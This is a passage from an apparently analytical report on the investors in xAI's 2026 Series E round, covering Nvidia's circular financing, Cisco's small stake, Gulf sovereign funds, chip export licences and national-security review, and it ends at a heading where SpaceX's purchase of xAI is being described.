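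The Fed is concerned that a strong company can promise to support a weak one "without having an immediate, direct effect on the balance sheets" of the strong one. Developers borrow against those promises. Life insurers, high-yield bond funds and private lenders hold the riskier parts of the resulting debt, and the largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to the technology companies, developers and vehicles involved. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, warned that this could make a sell-off worse, because "it is hard to know where risk resides". Of 23 market contacts that the Fed surveyed in the autumn, 87% named AI as a notable risk to the financial system, up from 50% in May.

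The International Monetary Fund also named circular financing as a concern in April, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026). The same summary describes a European Central Bank scenario in which AI revenue disappoints and the losses pass through private lending funds. In that scenario, pension funds would lose 5% to 6% of their assets and insurers about 4%, while banks would lose at most 1.3% of their equity. The Bank of England said on 26 November that the scale and breadth of AI financing was making the financial system more vulnerable, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The bank also credited the AI boom with supporting economic growth.

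The rating agency S&P put Nvidia on watch for a possible downgrade, according to the investment blog post *Nvidia's circular AI financing* (Mark, 2026). A downgrade would make Nvidia's guarantees less valuable to the lenders who rely on them, and it would affect the customers with the weakest credit most.

Academic work has concentrated on who bears the risk. In *Data Centers*, Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), a finance professor at Columbia Business School, argued that the new financing methods add debt and make risks harder to see, while the big cloud companies keep their high credit ratings. This conclusion is close to the Fed's. The researcher Advait Arun had described AI data centres as fragile partly because their financing was circular. PREA Quarterly (2026) reported that six months later Arun was less worried about many loans falling due at once, because developers had found a new way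 to sell bonds. Arun still saw danger in everything depending on a small number of companies.

*This is the problem with the circular AI economy* (Foroohar, 2026) compares Nvidia's vendor financing to a Jenga tower. The comparison overstates how easily Nvidia would fall, given its cash, but it fits the smaller companies that rely on Nvidia's promises to borrow.

### Shares in customers as a competition problem

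Investing in customers can also harm competition, even if every sale is genuine. Competition authorities in several countries have asked Nvidia about its stakes in AI developers. If Nvidia favoured those developers when chips were scarce, a competitor that got its chips a few months late could lose its place among the leaders. Nvidia has a reason not to favour them too openly, because that would offend the cloud companies that are its largest customers.

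Nvidia has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which compete with one another, so the financial information it may receive as a shareholder is another concern.

Competing chipmakers have the most obvious complaint. AMD has less money to invest than Nvidia, so it may lose an order to a chip that is no better but comes with financing. Smaller buyers may lose too. If Nvidia invests in favoured customers instead of lowering its prices, as the account of high GPU prices suggests, universities and start-ups without an Nvidia investment pay full price.

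These worries are mostly theoretical for xAI, because Musk controlled the votes and AMD had bought shares alongside Nvidia in 2024. An agreement that kept rivals' chips out of xAI's data centres would be far more serious than a minority stake, and Nvidia has such an agreement for OpenAI's Ohio site.

### Which accusation fits xAI?

No public evidence supports an accusation of false accounting in the xAI round. The chips exist. Investors with no chips to sell bought the same shares as Nvidia, so Nvidia was probably not overpaying to disguise a discount on its chips.

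Nvidia did fund some purchases of its own chips, but on a small scale. Even if it had put $2 billion into the Series E, that would have been only a tenth of the round, and xAI could have spent it on other things. Nvidia's investment is tied much more closely to its sales in Valor's vehicle. If Nvidia supplied the maximum share of equity allowed under the October 2025 plan, it put about $500 million into one of the actual deals, towards $5.4 billion of chips. About 9 cents of each dollar of those sales would then have been Nvidia's own money, and the other 91 cents would have come from Valor's other investors and from lenders.

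Those 91 cents did not come from people using Grok either. Critics are therefore right that xAI's chip purchases were a poor guide to what users would pay for, but Nvidia's investment was not the main reason. Outside investors were betting their own money on future revenue, and they could all have been wrong even without circular financing.

There was a real risk that losses would spread between November 2025 and February 2026, when xAI had to support itself financially. If it had failed then, Nvidia would have lost most or all of the value of its xAI shares, perhaps part of its stake in the vehicle, and a large customer. Valor would have been trying to sell or lease tens of thousands of used GPUs in competition with Nvidia's new ones.

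Nvidia could have absorbed the loss. Even if it had received all of the AI segment's capital spending in 2025 and the full value of the first leased purchase, the total would have been about $18 billion, or 8% of Nvidia's $216 billion of sales in the financial year to January 2026. The vehicle's other investors were much more exposed to xAI.

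## Why Cisco invested

Cisco makes the switches and routers that carry data between computers. xAI named it as a strategic investor alongside Nvidia, but Cisco probably put only about $25 million into the Series E, or 0.1% of the round. Nvidia could hope that its money would help xAI buy more chips, but $25 million would not have paid for much networking equipment, so Cisco must have wanted something else.

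### What the network does in a GPU cluster

A cluster is a large group of GPUs connected so that they can work on one model together. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its answers, in many small steps. In a common arrangement the cluster holds many copies of the model, and each step works like this:

1. Each copy processes different examples.
2. Its GPUs calculate how every parameter should change to improve the results.
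3. The copies exchange these changes over the network and average them.
4. Every copy applies the same average, and the next step begins.

The next step normally has to wait until the averaging is finished, so one slow link can hold up thousands of GPUs.

Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters and each copy is spread over 64 GPUs. Each GPU then handles about 1.6 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, it has 3.1 gigabytes of changes to share, and a standard averaging method makes it send about twice that. A link of 400 gigabits per second carries 50 gigabytes per second, so the exchange takes about 0.125 seconds. If congestion halves the speed, it takes 0.25 seconds. The share of time that the GPUs spend waiting is

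idle share = exchange time / (calculation time + exchange time)

If the calculation takes one second, the GPUs are idle for 11% of the time on the fast network and 20% on the congested one. For the $5.4 billion of chips in one of Valor's purchases, the difference is like leaving about $480 million of them switched off. Real training software loses less time because it starts sending the first results while the GPUs are still calculating, but a buyer on this scale still has good reason to pay for a fast network.

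### Links within and between data centres

The fastest links connect GPUs in the same server or rack, and in Nvidia's systems they are usually Nvidia's own. Switches connect the racks. Most large clusters use either InfiniBand, which Nvidia sells, or Ethernet, an open standard that many manufacturers support and ordinary offices also use.

Connecting two data centres takes different equipment, mainly routers and optical devices that send data through long fibre cables. Distance causes little delay within one city, since light crosses 20 kilometres of fibre in about a tenth of a millisecond. Capacity is the harder problem, because the thousands of GPUs at each site share far fewer cables between sites than they have inside the building.

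xAI needed both kinds of network. It already had two Colossus sites, and a week before the round Musk said it had bought another building, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI raises $20B funding round backed by Nvidia and Cisco* (2026). This was reportedly a former warehouse outside Memphis. Musk expected the expansion to bring Colossus to 2 gigawatts of electricity.

### Whose equipment Colossus uses

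The known network equipment in Colossus comes from Nvidia. It includes Spectrum-X, the Ethernet system that xAI picked for its expansion in December 2024. Nvidia therefore had much of the networking business at Colossus a year before xAI named Cisco as an investor.

What Cisco sells to xAI is less clear. The words "continue to support" in the January announcement suggest that Cisco was already a supplier, but xAI named no Cisco products and gave no amounts. Cisco could be supplying office networks, security software, or the routers that connect xAI's sites. It could also hope to sell switches for later clusters. Spectrum-X uses Ethernet, so xAI could buy Cisco switches without changing standards, although mixing suppliers within a cluster makes faults harder to trace.

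Cisco needed customers like xAI. It leads the overall market for Ethernet switches and routers, but Finviz's *Cisco's AI Infrastructure Is Finally Winning Over Hyperscalers* says that Cisco had been losing out to Nvidia and Arista Networks, an American specialist in data centre switches, in equipping the largest AI data centres.

Cisco and Nvidia are also partners. In May 2025, Cisco announced that it would be a technology partner of the AI Infrastructure Partnership, a group that invests in data centres and supporting infrastructure (Cisco, 2025). BlackRock, Global Infrastructure Partners, Microsoft, Nvidia, xAI and Abu Dhabi's MGX lead the group. Cisco was already working with xAI and two of its other backers, Nvidia and MGX, eight months before the Series E announcement. Nvidia and Cisco both benefit when xAI builds another data centre, but they compete to supply its network.

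### How much Cisco put in

xAI gave no amount for Cisco, and Cisco's results for its 2026 financial year give only totals for its investments. The best evidence is Cisco's 13F for 30 June 2026. Arkolith's *Cisco Systems, Inc* (2026), a copy of the filing's data, lists 237,400 SpaceX shares worth $40.6 million, rounded to the nearest hundred shares.

Converting Cisco's holding in the same way as Valor's gives about 331,300 Series E shares, which cost $25.0 million at $75.46 each. Because of rounding, the exact cost could be between $24.997 million and $25.008 million. A range that narrow would include a whole number of millions by chance only about 1% of the time, so Cisco very probably bought $25 million of Series E shares.

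The figure also suggests that Cisco had not invested earlier. At the Series C and Series D prices, the same shares would have cost $7.2 million and $12.1 million, amounts an investor is less likely to choose.

A 13F does not cover stakes in private funds, so Cisco could have put more money behind xAI through one, such as Valor's chip vehicle, without reporting it there. But Nvidia is the only investor in the vehicle that Apollo named, and a fund set up to buy GPUs would be an unusual investment for a company that sells network switches.

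### What the shares have earned

SpaceX's listing gave Cisco's stake a market price:

| Date | Price per SpaceX share | Value of Cisco's stake | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series E purchase | $105.32 (equivalent) | $25.0 million | – |
| Listing, June 2026 | $135.00 | $32.0 million | $7.0 million |
| 30 June 2026 | about $171 | $40.6 million | $15.6 million |
| 4 August 2026 | $125.33 | $29.8 million | $4.8 million |

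The August price comes from Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026). The shares fell more than 8% in after-hours trading that day, which would have removed about half the remaining gain.

In its August results, Cisco (2026) reported investment gains of $869 million for the three months to 25 July and $1,398 million for the year. Even at the high price of 30 June, Cisco's gain on its SpaceX shares was less than 2% of the quarterly figure, so nearly all of the gains must have come from other holdings.

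### Cisco Investments and its other holdings

Cisco bought its stake through Cisco Investments, its unit that buys minority stakes in technology firms. The unit launched a $1 billion fund for AI companies in 2024. Derek Idemoto, who runs Cisco Investments, wrote in *2025 Year in Review* that Cisco created the fund because it expected AI to transform infrastructure and wanted its stakes in other companies to leave it "positioned where it mattered most". The review does not mention xAI.

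Many of the fund's companies are small, and Cisco can use or resell what they make. Cisco Investments has backed Lightning AI, which helps companies develop and run AI models, Maven AGI, which works on customer service, and GetReal Security, which detects deepfakes. It has also invested in World Labs, which works on "spatial intelligence", AI that can understand and generate three-dimensional scenes. Neetta Shetty, who is responsible for working with these companies after Cisco invests, wrote that Cisco had become a design partner and customer for several of them.

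xAI was a different kind of investment because it mattered to Cisco mainly as a buyer of equipment. The closest parallel is CoreWeave, the AI cloud company, in which Cisco held shares worth $105.9 million at the end of June, according to Arkolith. Apart from two index funds, CoreWeave and SpaceX were by far the largest holdings in the filing. Both operate huge numbers of GPUs, and Nvidia owns shares in both.

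Idemoto called the relationship between AI construction and Cisco's investments "a virtuous cycle", in which demand for infrastructure guides the investments and the investments strengthen Cisco's partners. Critics of circular financing object to much the same loop, but Cisco's part in it is small. It spent $946 million on stakes in private companies in the year to July 2026, up from between $175 million and $383 million in each of the previous five years, according to figures on edgar.tools. Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in nine months.

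The difference is larger still for xAI. Nvidia held about 122.8 million SpaceX shares on 30 June, as Fortune (2026) reported from a regulatory filing. That is more than 500 times as many as Cisco held.

### Cisco's AI orders

Cisco's AI business grew quickly during the year in which it invested. The figures it emphasises are for orders from hyperscalers:

| Period | AI orders from hyperscalers |
|---|---|
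| August to October 2025 | $1.3 billion |
| November 2025 to April 2026 | about $4.0 billion |
| May to July 2026 | $4.0 billion |
| Whole financial year | $9.3 billion |

The second amount is the yearly total minus the other two amounts. In May, Cisco raised its target for the year's AI orders from $5 billion to $9 billion, according to Fortune (2026).

Cisco's revenue is lower than its orders because orders become revenue only when it delivers the equipment. Cisco earned about $4 billion from hyperscalers for AI infrastructure in the 2026 financial year, and in August it forecast $7.5 billion for the next one. Chuck Robbins, the chief executive, raised that forecast to $9 billion in November, or 12% of Cisco's expected revenue, according to Narcisi's *Cisco CEO Sees 'Multi-Billion-Dollar Networking Super Cycle'* (2026). Networking revenue in the quarter to 24 October was $11.1 billion,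 up 43% from a year earlier. Orders for all of Cisco's products rose 21%, according to AlphaSense's *Cisco Systems Inc Earnings*.

None of this shows that investing in xAI brought Cisco any business. xAI builds data centres for its own models and is not a hyperscaler in the usual sense, so the order figures may not include its purchases. Hyperscalers placed billions of dollars of orders without needing Cisco's money, which suggests that Cisco can win large AI customers on the quality of its equipment.

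### Sales, return or standing?

Selling equipment to xAI is an obvious aim, and a small amount of extra business would cover the cost of the stake. Cisco's gross margin on products was 62.6% in the quarter to July 2026, so by the same break-even calculation as for Nvidia, about $40 million of extra sales would make up for losing the whole $25 million. If a tenth of the AI segment's capital spending in 2025 went on networks, Cisco would need about 3% of that $1.3 billion or so to break even.

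But Cisco's $25 million could not have made those sales possible, because it equaled only about 17 hours of the segment's capital spending at the 2025 rate. The stake, roughly 0.01% of xAI, gave Cisco no power over what xAI ordered. The investment could help sales only through goodwill and better contacts with xAI's engineers and managers.

Cisco also has a much larger way to finance customers, through loans, leases and similar arrangements. Customers owed it $8.3 billion under these at the end of July 2026, up from $6.5 billion a year earlier, and nearly all of the increase came in the last three months. Cisco was a cautious lender before the telecom crash, and the total is still modest for a company with $63.3 billion of annual revenue. But that quarter's increase was about 70 times Cisco's probable investment in xAI, so its loans and leases are a better place to look for vendor financing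 than its xAI stake. Cisco's balance sheet does not identify the borrowers.

Financial return is a weaker explanation for the company as a whole. The gain on 30 June was about 0.1% of Cisco's $13.3 billion annual profit, and Cisco excludes investment gains from the adjusted profit figures it publishes alongside the official ones. The Cisco Investments team may well have expected the shares to rise, and would have had little reason to buy them otherwise, but that does not explain why Cisco chose xAI over the many other companies whose shares might rise.

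The evidence best fits the explanation that Cisco wanted standing in the AI market. Valor's funds probably invested at least 37 times as much as Cisco, yet SiliconANGLE's headline named Nvidia and Cisco as the backers. The trade publication Converge Digest took their participation as a sign of "tighter coupling" between AI developers and their chip and network suppliers. Cisco had been losing AI business to Nvidia and Arista, and $25 million was a cheap way to appear beside Nvidia as a supplier to one of the world's largest GPU clusters. The investment also matches Idemoto's stated aim of being "positioned where it mattered most".

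Reputation is useful to Cisco mainly because it may lead to sales, at xAI or elsewhere. The publicity probably had little influence on the hyperscalers, which test network equipment themselves and had begun ordering more from Cisco before xAI announced the round. It may have had more influence on smaller AI companies, which have fewer engineers to compare suppliers and may copy what the largest builders use.

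## Why Qatar and Abu Dhabi invested

Unlike Nvidia and Cisco, the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) and Abu Dhabi's MGX did not sell chips or switches to xAI. But they may have had reasons to invest beyond the return on the shares, because their governments wanted several things from the United States, including AI chips and political support. Both funds had owned xAI shares since December 2024, and neither has said how much it invested in the Series E.

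### A general fund and an AI fund

Qatar set up QIA in 2005 to protect and grow the country's financial assets and to diversify its economy, according to W.Media's *QIA invests in Anthropic as part of US$ 13 billion fundraise*. QIA invests the country's income, much of it from liquefied natural gas exports, across many industries and countries. It managed $524 billion in September 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Blue Owl, xAI Bets Boost Qatar Fund’s $500 Billion US Pledge* (2025), and Zawya put the figure at more than $580 billion in May 2026. Mohammed Al-Sowaidi became its chief executive in late 2024. Mohammed Al-Hardan leads its technology investments and wants to invest early and widely, according to GuruFocus' *Qatar Just Crashed the AI Party*.

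MGX invests only in AI and related technology. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi's $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) reports that Abu Dhabi conceived it in 2023, soon after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Mubadala, one of the emirate's sovereign funds, and the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 founded it in 2024. MGX wants to manage more than $100 billion. In July 2026 it closed its first fund at $49 billion, with backers from the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe, according to Quartz (2026). It therefore also invests some money from outside Abu Dhabi.

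The same few people make decisions at MGX and at the companies around it. MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which includes Abu Dhabi. Sharjah24's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX first board meeting of 2026* (2026) lists Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs Mubadala, and Peng Xiao, who runs G42, among the board members who met in February 2026. G42 needs large numbers of Nvidia chips, so this board is a good place to start looking for a connection between MGX's investments and chip supplies.

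The same xAI stake matters more to MGX than to QIA. A $1 billion purchase would have been about 0.2% of QIA's assets in September 2025, but 2% of MGX's first fund.

QIA may have committed to the Series E months before xAI announced it. Bloomberg reported on 29 September 2025 that the fund had joined a $10 billion xAI round at a $200 billion valuation. xAI sold no separate series of shares at that valuation, so that round was most likely an early version of the Series E, which grew to twice the size at a higher price.

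### Stakes in competing AI companies

Both funds also own shares in Anthropic, one of xAI's main competitors. QIA invested in three consecutive Anthropic rounds, in September 2025, February 2026 and May 2026. MGX co-led the February round, invested again in May, and bought more shares when Anthropic listed in November, according to Varghese (2026) in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*.

MGX has backed OpenAI even more persistently. Sharjah24's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s second board meeting of 2026* (2026) reported that MGX co-led OpenAI's $122 billion round in 2026, the fifth time it had added to its original investment. MGX also holds stakes in Databricks, which helps businesses build AI applications with their own data, and Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design drugs.

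An investor who believed that xAI would beat its competitors would have little reason to finance them. QIA and MGX more likely expect AI as a whole to become very valuable and don't want to guess which company will profit most. Anthropic's rise shows how this can work. Its February round valued it at $380 billion and its May round at $965 billion, including $65 billion of new money. Ignoring any other new shares, the February investors' stake rose in value by a factor of

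(965 − 65) / 380 = 2.37

An investor who put $1 billion into that February round and $1 billion into xAI's Series E could have lost the whole xAI investment and still been $370 million ahead on paper by the end of May.

MGX told Bloomberg that it had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion on its Anthropic stake on 19 November, as much as xAI had announced for the entire Series E. MGX led or co-led rounds at Anthropic and OpenAI but was one of many participants at xAI. Nothing suggests that either Gulf fund was as committed to Musk as Valor and Baron were.

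Stakes in three AI developers protect an investor if one of them fails, but not if there is a general fall in what people will pay for AI. QIA has hundreds of billions of dollars in other industries, which would limit its overall losses from such a fall, whereas MGX has nearly everything in AI.

### Income after oil and gas

The funds' own statements support the financial motive best. QIA (2026) said its third investment in Anthropic was part of a strategy of backing "category-defining technology companies" with "patient capital", meaning money it does not need back soon. When MGX's board first met, chief executive Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi said the company would create "an AI-focused investment powerhouse for Abu Dhabi", according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office.

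Gulf governments also want AI businesses at home. *The Gulf states are betting big on AI* (Hancock, 2026) reported that the UAE wants AI to contribute 40% of its gross domestic product (GDP) by 2031, and that Saudi Arabia is aiming for 12% by the end of the decade. Shares in xAI do almost nothing for these targets, because GDP counts what a country produces within its borders. A gain on the shares would make Abu Dhabi wealthier without adding to the UAE's GDP. To meet its target, the UAE needs software companies, skilled workers and data centres, and the data centres need chips that the US government must approve for export.

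### Chip licences and investment pledges

Under rules from Joe Biden's presidency, American companies needed a US government licence for every sale of advanced AI chips to the UAE or Saudi Arabia. Officials worried mainly that the chips, or the use of them, would reach China. Donald Trump's administration was more willing to approve sales, but it also wanted Gulf money for the United States:

| Date | What happened |
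|---|---|
| May 2025 | The US and the UAE agree on sales of up to 500,000 Nvidia processors a year and $1.4 trillion of UAE investment in the US over ten years |
| October 2025 | The US approves several billion dollars of Nvidia exports to the UAE, but none for G42 |
| November 2025 | The US allows G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each |
| May 2026 | The first Nvidia chips arrive for a large new data centre campus in Abu Dhabi |
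| July 2026 | The US lifts its restrictions on AI chip exports to the UAE |

The US and the UAE were to match each other's contributions dollar for dollar, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, held up chip deliveries because the UAE had not completed its investments, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang frustrated by UAE AI chip delay, claims report*. The US issued the first licences only after the UAE made concrete plans to invest a similar amount in the US, according to The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025).

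The US therefore did connect chips to UAE investment. There is no public evidence that MGX's xAI shares counted towards the UAE's $1.4 trillion pledge, which Fortune (2025) noted was well over twice the country's annual GDP. The shares might have qualified, since xAI was spending its investors' money on data centres in Tennessee. But the UAE is unlikely to have used them to bargain for chips, because MGX had first invested in xAI five months before the May 2025 agreement, and even the whole $20 billion Series E would have covered only 1.4% of the pledge.

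In September 2025, Bloomberg described QIA's investments in xAI and Anthropic, along with about $1 billion for a data centre venture with the American firm Blue Owl, as progress on the fund's pledge to invest $500 billion in the US, an amount nearly as large as the whole fund. The link to the pledge is Bloomberg's, and QIA had already bought xAI shares in 2024, before the pledge, so the pledge cannot explain its initial interest. The article did not connect the xAI stake to chips, and Qatar received none of the chips that the US approved in November 2025.

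The July 2026 rule moved the UAE into the same export category as long-standing US allies, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), so G42 could buy chips without the security conditions attached to earlier shipments. Before then, G42 had received only a first batch of unknown size. If access to chips was ever a reason for Abu Dhabi to buy shares in American AI companies, it became a much weaker one that month. MGX still invested in Anthropic again in November, which fits the financial motive better.

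### Data centres at home

A stake in an AI company could also help persuade that company to build in the investor's country. In Abu Dhabi, G42 is developing Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt data centre on a campus planned for 5 gigawatts, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. In June, Hancock reported that the first 200 megawatts should be running before the end of 2026. Neither QIA nor MGX has announced a comparable project with xAI.

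MGX also owns data centre businesses outside the Gulf. It bought Aligned Data Centers, an American operator, with partners, and expected its portfolio companies to have contracts for more than 8 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026. MGX therefore stands to gain when AI developers grow, because they rent such capacity. It has less to gain in this way from xAI than from most developers, because xAI prefers to build its own data centres.

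### Standing in Washington

Sovereign funds have helped Gulf governments gain influence abroad, particularly in the US, as Semafor observed in March 2026. The funds' promises to invest in America were central to Trump's tour of the Gulf in May 2025. Just Security mentions speculation that the Gulf states committed to American AI to secure US support for their defence even after the world stops needing their oil. If so, the 2026 war with Iran was a disappointment, since it led to Iranian attacks on the Gulf states.

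Doing business with President Trump's family was a far more obvious way for Abu Dhabi to seek favour in Washington than buying a minority stake in xAI. Before the US approved chips for G42 in November 2025, Sheikh Tahnoon had bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of Trump and Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy. MGX used a digital currency issued by that company to pay for a $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance. Neither deal proves that anyone exchanged money for chip licences.

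Qatar and Abu Dhabi may have valued good relations with Musk in themselves. The Circuit's *Gulf funds build future influence in backing Elon Musk’s ventures* (2026) counted Mubadala among SpaceX's largest investors even before SpaceX bought xAI. Abu Dhabi had therefore invested in both companies, through Mubadala and MGX, by the time they merged. Two other Abu Dhabi companies, International Holding Company and Alpha Dhabi, had invested in SpaceX in 2022.

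### Saudi Arabia's $3 billion

The largest Gulf investment in the Series E with a published amount came from Saudi Arabia, which xAI had not mentioned in January. Humain, an AI company owned by the main Saudi sovereign fund, the Public Investment Fund (PIF), announced on 18 February 2026 that it had put $3 billion into the round (Bowden, 2026, *xAI Receives $3B Investment From Saudi Arabia’s HUMAIN*). That is $1 billion more than Tesla invested and three times the minimum for Valor's funds.

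Humain did not say when it paid. Hancock's date of February is probably that of the announcement. Humain must have bought its xAI shares by 2 February, the date of the merger, because SpaceX exchanged them for its own. Its $3 billion was part of the announced $20 billion, since xAI had issued only $19.4 billion of Series E shares by then. If Humain paid in January, it supplied about half of the $5.9 billion that xAI received after the new year. xAI may have left Humain off its 6 January list of investors because the purchase was not yet complete, or Humain may have been one of the unnamed "other key partners".

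Humain called itself a "significant minority shareholder". At the Series E price, $3 billion bought about 39.8 million shares, or 1.2% of xAI. Humain published no special terms, such as a board seat or a right to buy more shares.

#### The data centre agreement

Humain had a business reason to invest that QIA and MGX lacked. In November 2025, at a US-Saudi investment forum in Washington, it and xAI agreed to develop more than 500 megawatts of data centres and to make Grok available in Saudi Arabia. If xAI becomes the main user of those data centres, Humain will, much like Nvidia, be a supplier that owns shares in its customer. Some of the $3 billion could then return to Humain as payment for computing power, although xAI was free to spend it in Memphis.

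The planned 500 megawatts of data centre capacity needs far more chips than the US had approved. Soliman's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (Middle East Institute, 2026) estimates that a gigawatt of computing takes roughly 500,000 chips, so 500 megawatts would take 250,000. Humain's licence for 35,000 covers 14% of that. Just Security estimates that 35,000 chips fill a 100-megawatt data centre, which is still only a fifth of the planned capacity.

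Humain received at least some of its chips in December 2025 but has shown little sign of rapid progress since. In May 2026 its executives described ambitious building plans on a well-known Saudi podcast but gave few details, and some listeners mocked them online. The July rule that freed the UAE from chip licences did not cover Saudi Arabia.

Investing in xAI may have helped Humain keep a partner that could easily have built elsewhere. It may also have helped in Washington, where Humain still needed approval for more chips, but there is no evidence that US officials asked for the investment. The xAI agreement and the first chip licence both date from November 2025, before the investment became public.

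### State money in a defence contractor

The Series E investors bought into a company that already worked for the US government, and within weeks they owned shares in SpaceX, which launches military satellites. Foreign shareholders in such a company raise concerns because they might influence its decisions or learn government secrets.

QIA and MGX appear to have little formal influence over xAI. Musk held a majority of the company's votes, and the entire Series E amounted to only 8% of the company. Neither fund has announced a board seat. A shareholder with a few per cent of the shares and no seat cannot appoint managers, direct contracts or stop a sale. The funds' main source of influence would be xAI's need for more money, since a company that raises billions of dollars every few months has reason to keep large investors happy.

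It is harder to judge from outside what information the investors receive. A private company may share its plans and finances with a large investor that has little or no voting power. MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, is also the UAE's national security adviser, so what MGX learns as an investor could interest him in that role. There is no evidence that he received sensitive information from xAI.

#### What the US government can do

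The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for national security risks. It can impose conditions to reduce those risks, and the president can suspend or block a deal. Vote Smart's *Waters, Brown Ask CFIUS to Evaluate National Security Risks of PGA Tour* reproduces a summary of these powers from a dispute over Saudi investment in golf.

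CFIUS originally reviewed purchases that gave a foreign buyer control of a US business. A 2018 law extended its powers to some smaller stakes in companies with critical technology or sensitive personal data. The stake must come with a board or observer seat, access to important non-public technical information, or involvement in certain decisions. xAI owned X and so had personal data on hundreds of millions of people. CFIUS's power to review the Gulf stakes therefore depends more on the rights attached to them than on their size, and those rights are not public. CFIUS also keeps its reviews confidential, so it may have examined the purchases even though no review has been announced.

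The film company Paramount made the usual argument against a CFIUS review of a much larger deal, in which funds from Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Abu Dhabi were to own 38.5% of a combined media company. It argued that no review was needed because the funds would have no governance rights. Democratic members of Congress replied that the arrangement could still give foreign entities influence and access to the personal data of millions of Americans, according to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo. The concern about influence is much weaker for xAI, where Humain had 1.2%, but the concern about data applies to both companies.

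The Department of Defense has its own rules requiring contractors to report and limit foreign ownership, control or influence. Three days after SpaceX bought xAI, Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim asked the department about these rules. According to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren, Kim Warn That Undisclosed Investments in SpaceX by Chinese Interests* (2026), their letter concerned Chinese investors who had reportedly hidden their identities and might obtain details of SpaceX's contracts or suppliers. The letter did not accuse the Gulf funds of anything. QIA and MGX were also open about being shareholders, so the senators' main concern, secrecy, did not apply to them.

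#### Chips and data reaching China

The fears about China mostly concern what Gulf companies do with chips at home. G42 reportedly had ties to the Chinese technology company Huawei, and US intelligence agencies had warned about the UAE's wider relationship with China. A Chinese company would not need to smuggle hardware if it could rent computing power in an Emirati data centre over the internet. Export licences had restricted such remote use, and Just Security warns that those limits ended for the UAE when the licences did. The US may also now find it harder to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft in the region.

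Owning xAI shares doesn't give a fund chips or model weights, so the worry barely applies to QIA's and MGX's stakes. It applies more to Humain's agreement, under which chips and possibly xAI's models would move to Saudi Arabia. The US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the November approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" for both G42 and Humain, but did not list the requirements.

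The UAE's government has responded to these fears more than its funds have. Yousef Al Otaiba, the ambassador in Washington, said in 2025 that the arrangement with the US set a new "Gold Standard" for securing AI models, chips and data, and called the chip approvals a milestone in a "trusted and enduring partnership", according to The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2025). Emirati officials have also reportedly promised that G42 will become an American company with mostly American owners, which would give US authorities more oversight of it. In its February board statement on xAI, MGX said only that the directors had reviewed the investment and the merger.

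### The war and the funds' money

The war with Iran began at the end of February 2026, after the Series E investors had paid, so it did not affect the round, but it tested whether Gulf states would remain dependable investors. Iran responded to US and Israeli strikes by attacking the Gulf states, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz cut off their main shipping route for oil and gas. Al Sayegh, Maccioni and colleagues reported for Reuters that by 6 March the attacks had halted production at Qatar's LNG sites, the source of much of QIA's money. Analysts told them that a long war could force finance ministries to draw on the sovereign funds.

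Less than a week later, an unnamed Gulf official told Reuters that three of the region's four largest economies, which the official did not name, were reviewing their investments. The reviews covered possible sales and withdrawals from earlier pledges, according to Mills, Uppal and Maccioni. The Arab Center Washington DC's *Protection or Vulnerability?* estimates that about $2 trillion of the Gulf funds' $6 trillion was in the US, so American markets had a great deal at stake.

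QIA, PIF, Mubadala and two other Abu Dhabi funds together invested almost $26 billion from March to May, most of it in developed countries. Fortune (2026) described this as an increase, but it was not high compared with 2025. Seven large Gulf funds invested $119 billion that year, according to an estimate cited by the Council on Foreign Relations, or about $30 billion a quarter. The comparison is rough because the two groups of funds differ, but it suggests that the war neither stopped the investing nor led to a boom.

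AI was among the last investments the funds were likely to cut. QIA and MGX both invested in Anthropic's $65 billion round in May, almost three months into the war. Analysts quoted by EnterpriseAM in March had expected QIA to use any windfall from higher LNG prices to invest more abroad. But Qatar had to resume gas exports to collect that windfall, so QIA probably paid for its May investment with money it already had.

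The war also made American data centres look safer than Gulf ones. Iranian drones and missiles hit data centres in Bahrain and the UAE, and Amazon's servers in both countries were still offline in July. Before the war, the UAE could connect a 100-megawatt data centre in about 22 months, compared with two years in the US. Just Security calculated that a data centre in the UAE would earn less than one in the US if the war added six months to construction, 10% to building costs other than computing equipment, and a yearly insurance charge of 0.5% of the investment. A stake in xAI gave QIA and MGX a share in data centres in Tennessee, out of range of Iran's missiles.

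## February to December 2026: the stakes become SpaceX shares

SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026, less than four weeks after xAI announced the Series E. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at about $1 trillion, and SpaceX paid almost entirely in its own shares. The Series E investors exchanged their preferred stock in an AI company for ordinary shares in a rocket and satellite internet company, in which xAI and X made up about a fifth of the value.

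### From xAI shares to SpaceX shares

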